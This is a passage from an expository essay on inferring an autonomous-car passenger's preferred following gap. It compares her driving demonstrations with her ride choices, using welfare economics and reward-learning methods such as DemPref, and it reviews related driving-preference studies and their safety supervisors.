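The main reason to follow her choice of ride is that it concerns how the car will drive. Palan and colleagues argue more generally that when people choose between behaviors, they respond to what they see the robot do, so their answers reflect how they want it to behave. Basu goes further and proposes methods for personalizing a car without any demonstrations.

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) offers a way to make this argument precise. They judge what is better for a person only by her choices. Roughly, one option is better than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. They use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of a situation that affect her choice but shouldn't count in judging the result, such as which option is labeled the status quo. To identify these conditions, they suggest asking what would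 change if somebody else chose for her. For example, if a planner has to give her a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would choose, because the color is the same whoever chooses.

By this test, being a passenger is part of what she experiences, because the car will brake for her whoever sets the gap. A one-second gap that she controls is therefore a different option from a one-second gap that the car controls, and driving never required her to choose between the two rides. Her driving doesn't contradict her choice of ride, and only that choice bears directly on what the car should do.

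An analyst could instead treat a gap as the same option whoever controls it, since Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw this line in different places. Her role would then be only an ancillary condition. She chooses one second in one role and two in the other, so neither gap is better by their standard. But if she could have had half a second in both roles and never took it, a car that keeps a half-second gap is worse for her than a car that keeps a gap of one or two seconds.

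They would also discard a choice made by someone who misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. If the commuter believes she is keeping a two-second gap when the gap is only one second, her driving is the same kind of mistake, which leaves only her choice of ride as evidence.

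One might argue for following the demonstrations because the driver has driven thousands of times and ridden in the car only twice. Beshears and colleagues do give more weight to experienced choices. In one of their examples, people with new credit cards paid four times as much in fees as people with at least four years of experience. But her experience is of driving, and she can become an experienced passenger only by riding, which may itself change what she approves of. Bernheim and Rangel are also skeptical of favoring the more common choice, because which choice is more common depends on how one counts, and because people may decide best in a rare situation.

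### Pooling both as evidence of one reward

Engineers often avoid taking sides by assuming that a person has a single reward and follows it imperfectly, both when she acts and when she chooses. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, works this way. In the notation used earlier, the probability of a set of weights $w$ after some demonstrations $\xi_i$ and choices $j$ is

$$P(w \mid \text{data}) \propto P(w)\,\exp\!\Big(\beta^D \sum_i w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\Big) \prod_j \frac{\exp(\beta^R\, w \cdot \Phi(\text{chosen}_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\beta^R\, w \cdot \Phi(\text{option}_{jk}))}$$

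The demonstrations turn the initial distribution $P(w)$ into a more informed prior, and each choice then updates that prior. The number $\beta^D$ is the assumed reliability of the person's demonstrations, and $\beta^R$ is the assumed reliability of their choices.

Suppose only two rewards are possible, one that favors the short gap and one that favors the long gap, and that they start out equally likely. Her demonstration is four times as likely if she wants the short gap. Her choice of ride is six times as likely if she wants the long one. The odds of long to short are then

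$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{6}{1} = \frac{6}{4}$$

which is a 60 percent chance that she wants the long gap.

The figures 4 and 6 depend on the reliabilities $\beta^D$ and $\beta^R$, and other values give different answers from the same drive and the same choice. If each reward scores its favored gap one point above the other, noisy rationality implies that a person picks the favored gap $e^{\beta}$ times as often, so 4 to 1 corresponds to $\beta^D = 1.39$ and 6 to 1 to $\beta^R = 1.79$.

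| $\beta^D$ | $\beta^R$ | Demonstration favors short | Choice favors long | Chance she wants the long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.79 | 4 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.69 | 1.79 | 2 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 1.79 | No preference | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 2.77 | 1.79 | 16 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 27% |
| 1.39 | 0.69 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |

An engineer who doubles $\beta^D$ has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that the car will follow closely. Repeated demonstrations have a similar effect because DemPref treats them as independent given the reward. Five drives at one second favor the short gap by 1,024 to 1, and the commuter would have to choose the long gap four times to outweigh them. If one habit produced all five drives, they deserve little more weight than a single drive.

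*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proposes measuring how reliable each kind of evidence is by fitting β separately for each kind while people pursue a known reward. In its simulations, when people erred a lot, the learner inferred better rewards with a fitted β than with a default of 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner became confident in the person's mistakes. Researchers who can't measure β well should therefore choose a low estimate.

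Fitting β also helped when people had systematic biases, but it may not help the commuter. Suppose researchers calibrate her by asking her to hold a two-second gap for ten minutes, and she does it perfectly. Her $\beta^D$ is then high, so her ordinary driving counts as strong evidence that she wants a one-second gap. But the test measured how well she can carry out a goal while driving, not whether her driving expresses what she wants as a passenger.

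Researchers also disagree about which evidence to collect first. Bıyık and colleagues prove, under their model's assumptions, that collecting demonstrations first and choices second is most efficient. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that this order isn't always best, because choices carry more information than demonstrations when people make many errors, even if both kinds of evidence have the same β.

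Palan and colleagues describe a variant of DemPref in which a person compares her own demonstration with generated movements. If she prefers a generated movement, it replaces her demonstration in the next comparison. They tested the variant in simulation but left it out of their user study. The commuter could use it to reject her own one-second drive in favor of a two-second ride. But the drive would still count towards the prior, so the software would keep treating it as evidence of what she wants.

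### When one person has two preferences

More evidence corrects random errors but not a wrong assumption about how the evidence was produced. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words assigns high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her actions assigns high probability to cake. At least one of them is wrong, and multiplying their likelihoods doesn't reveal which.

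If the commuter's driving points to a gap of 1 second and her choices of ride point to 2 seconds, each with a standard error of 0.1, pooling them as equally good measurements of one number gives 1.5 seconds with a standard error of 0.07. The pooled estimate has a smaller standard error than either original estimate, but it is a gap she doesn't want as a driver or as a passenger.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend spreading belief over a wider range of rewards when sources conflict. Their algorithm simulates behavior that follows one inferred reward part of the time and the other for the rest, in varying proportions, and finds a reward that explains each mixture. They prove that, judged by the person's true reward, following any of these rewards is at least as good as following the worse of the original two. For the commuter, every value between one and two seconds would remain possible.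 According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), the method requires a lot of computation and works only for linear rewards in small environments whose states can all be listed. It still assumes that the commuter has one true reward.

The alternative is to infer a reward for each role. The earlier example in which a close approach cost her 0.5 as a driver and 1.0 as a passenger already did this. The two rewards don't have to be unrelated, since someone who hates hard braking as a driver probably hates it as a passenger too. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, use a model that could link them. They combine passengers' choices with a cheap numerical score of driving quality by learning two functions, one of which is

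$$g_{\text{passenger}}(s) = \rho\, g_{\text{score}}(s) + \delta(s)$$

Here $s$ is a setting of the car's controller, $\rho$ is how closely passengers' judgments follow the score, and $\delta$ is a correction the software learns. The paper doesn't use the model to separate driving from riding, but an engineer could define the score as how well a setting fits the commuter's own driving.

As a simplified example for the gap, suppose data from other people show that passengers want 0.5 seconds more than they keep as drivers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. From her driving alone, the software predicts that the commuter wants a ride at 1.5 seconds, give or take 0.5. Her choices then point to 2 seconds, give or take 0.25. Weighting each figure by its precision gives 1.9 seconds. The software starts with a reasonable guess from her driving and then relies mostly on her choices, without changing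 its estimate of how she likes to drive.

One objection is that separate rewards can explain anything. An engineer who assigns a person one reward for driving and another for riding could add a third for rain and a fourth for mornings when she is late. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if every detail of a situation is part of the option, no option comes up twice, and past choices give little guidance. The reply is to separate the roles only if doing so predicts new choices better. The separation passes a version of this test in Käthner and Griesche's study, where people's driving helped to predict a preferred style that often differed from their own.

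Another objection is that she may have one preference but act on it inconsistently, which repeated observations can test. Suppose she acts on her preference four times in five when driving and six times in seven when choosing a ride, and each role's preference is equally likely to be for a short or long gap. One drive with a short gap and one choice of the long gap favor separate preferences over a single one by only 1.75 to 1. Three of each favor separate preferences by about 25 to 1.

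Consistency can't show whether she prefers a short gap or keeps one out of habit, because her driving would look the same either way. She could find out by keeping a two-second gap for a week when she drives. The answer matters less for Monday's ride, because her choices as a passenger are the better guide in either case.

### Two learners tested in simulation

*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* starts from driving data and then lets a passenger overrule it. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues used recorded driving on a test track to build a virtual passenger that selects whichever ride fits the recordings better. It can compare thousands of controller settings without anyone sitting in a car. Those comparisons then guide the choice of rides to show the real passenger.

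The model treats the virtual passenger's answers as noisier than the real passenger's, much as DemPref uses separate reliabilities for demonstrations and choices. An engineer has to choose how much noisier. If each virtual answer counts a tenth as much as a real one, the experiment's 243 virtual comparisons count as much as about 24 real ones.

The choice of those comparisons probably matters as much as their weight. Out of more than 4.8 million possible pairs, the researchers kept the ones in which the virtual passenger's preference was strongest. These pairs mostly contrast sensible driving with extreme driving. They can teach the car to avoid speeds that hardly anyone would choose, while leaving finer choices, such as a gap of one second or two, to the passenger. The researchers didn't test this for gaps, because the five settings they adjusted covered only acceleration, braking, cornering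 and jerkiness.

In one run, the method's starting setting was as good as the one an ordinary preference learner reached after about 60 comparisons. The method also did better on average across five runs of each, and showed the passenger fewer extreme rides. But the simulated passenger was modeled on another driver on the same track, so the driving data were bound to be a fairly good guide to the passenger's preferences. A passenger who wants something quite different from what drivers do would be a harder test.

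*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* describes a system that learns from passengers' emotional responses. The software compares pairs of rides on a simulated highway, each lasting up to a minute. It assumes the passenger prefers the ride with the higher average emotion score, and updates its weights on speed, smoothness and motion sickness accordingly. The passenger doesn't have to remember two whole rides and compare them. A real car would need a way to detect the emotions.

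An average score can hide a brief scare. Suppose the commuter's score stays at 3 throughout a one-minute ride. On another ride of the same length, her score is 4 except for five seconds at −6, when the car gets too close to a truck. The second ride averages about 3.2, so the software counts it as preferred, although she might refuse to take it again.

The researchers tested a related problem with a simulated passenger named Zoey, who likes speed until she feels sick and then becomes extremely unhappy. Average emotion scores rose in seven of the nine scenarios. But when Zoey was very prone to motion sickness, her average score fell from 0.7 to −33, because she was over her threshold for 7.75 seconds in one of the four test rides. A weighted sum cannot represent a preference for going fast without ever getting sick.

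Emotion is also different from endorsement. The commuter may be tense because she is late, or nervous on a ride she would choose again. Bernheim, who with Rangel defines welfare by choice, argues that attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties. Followers of his approach would use her emotion score as a clue to whether she understood her options, but judge her welfare by her choice. In practice, an engineer can check whether the scores predict which ride she picks when she then has to take it.

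### Risks to others and uninformed approval

Now suppose the commuter's preferences are reversed, so that she keeps a two-second gap to the car ahead when she drives but enjoys a half-second gap as a passenger. Her approval shows that she likes the ride, but the people in the car ahead share the risk and no one has asked them. Neither her driving nor her rating shows how much danger they should accept.

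*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* keeps collision risk outside the learned weights. Passenger preferences make up half of the car's objective and collision risk the other half, and learning never changes that split. A separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and changes the command if it predicts a collision. The car had no collisions under the full method.

But keeping the weight on risk constant doesn't keep the risk itself constant. With a speed-loving simulated passenger who was very prone to motion sickness, the shortest time to collision in a test ride averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for a passenger who cared more about comfort. The supervisor couldn't guarantee safety either. In a few situations it found no safe command and could only choose the one that delayed the predicted violation longest. When the planner failed or the supervisor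 stepped in, the car sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits. In the worst case, its sideways acceleration reached 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s².

A minimum gap for everyone, which no rating can lower, would protect others better than a weight that a passenger's other preferences can override. The minimum would also have to apply to the backup systems. The car could still follow the passenger's preferences within these limits. Wang and colleagues use a different safeguard in a system that combines a driver's long-term style with immediate spoken instructions, such as a request to hurry. Experts check that the rewards the software generates from these instructions preserve safe driving. This safeguard depends on the experts anticipating the situations in which the car will use the reward.

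Uninformed approval is harder to deal with, because the person is mainly risking her own interests. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether the conclusion changes when a suspect choice is left out. It does in the example above, where the long gap has a 60 percent chance with both pieces of evidence, 86 percent without her driving, and 20 percent without her choice of ride. The engineers therefore need to find out which of the two choices she made with a good understanding of the risk.

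They could let her experience sudden braking at both gaps in a simulator and then ask her again. A leaflet would probably not be enough. Beshears and colleagues describe employees who still didn't join their employer's savings plan after filling in a two-page survey explaining that they were missing out on free money from it.

### When the car should ask

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the car does. If the car is 60 percent sure that she wants the long gap, keeping two seconds has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Offering her another choice, as reliable as the last one and independent of it, lowers that chance to 14 percent on average. If the car were already 95 percent sure, no single answer of that reliability could change its decision, and asking would only bother her.

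These figures assume she has one preference. If she may have one for driving and another for riding, the car should ask specifically about riding, since she might answer a question about gaps in general by describing how she drives. Basu also proposes asking people why they prefer an option. An answer such as "I can't tell whether it will brake" would suggest that a display showing what the car has detected might help more than a longer gap.

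The car can't wait for every answer before it moves, so it should favor actions that keep its options open. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated cook that has learned one reward for cake and another for toast. The cook should make dough, which both need, and then stop to find out more. In another example, an assistant has to book a flight for someone who says she wants the shortest but usually buys the cheapest. It should ask first, because a booking is hard to undo. The commuter's car can start with a two-second gap without asking, because she can easily shorten the gap if it annoys her, while a crash is irreversible.

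But starting at two seconds makes that gap the default, and she may keep it out of inertia. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that required new employees to decide within 30 days whether to join its savings plan. About 95 percent made the decision in time, and enrollment was between the levels seen when employees are enrolled by default and when they are not. A car could likewise give her a week at each gap and then require her to pick one.

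Bernheim and Rangel don't think a driver's answer has special authority when she is asked whether the car should learn from her driving or from her ratings. Her answer is another choice made in a different situation, and it could conflict with the others. She might say "drive like me" without knowing that she keeps only a one-second gap behind the car ahead, so the car should show her a ride based on each before acting on her answer.
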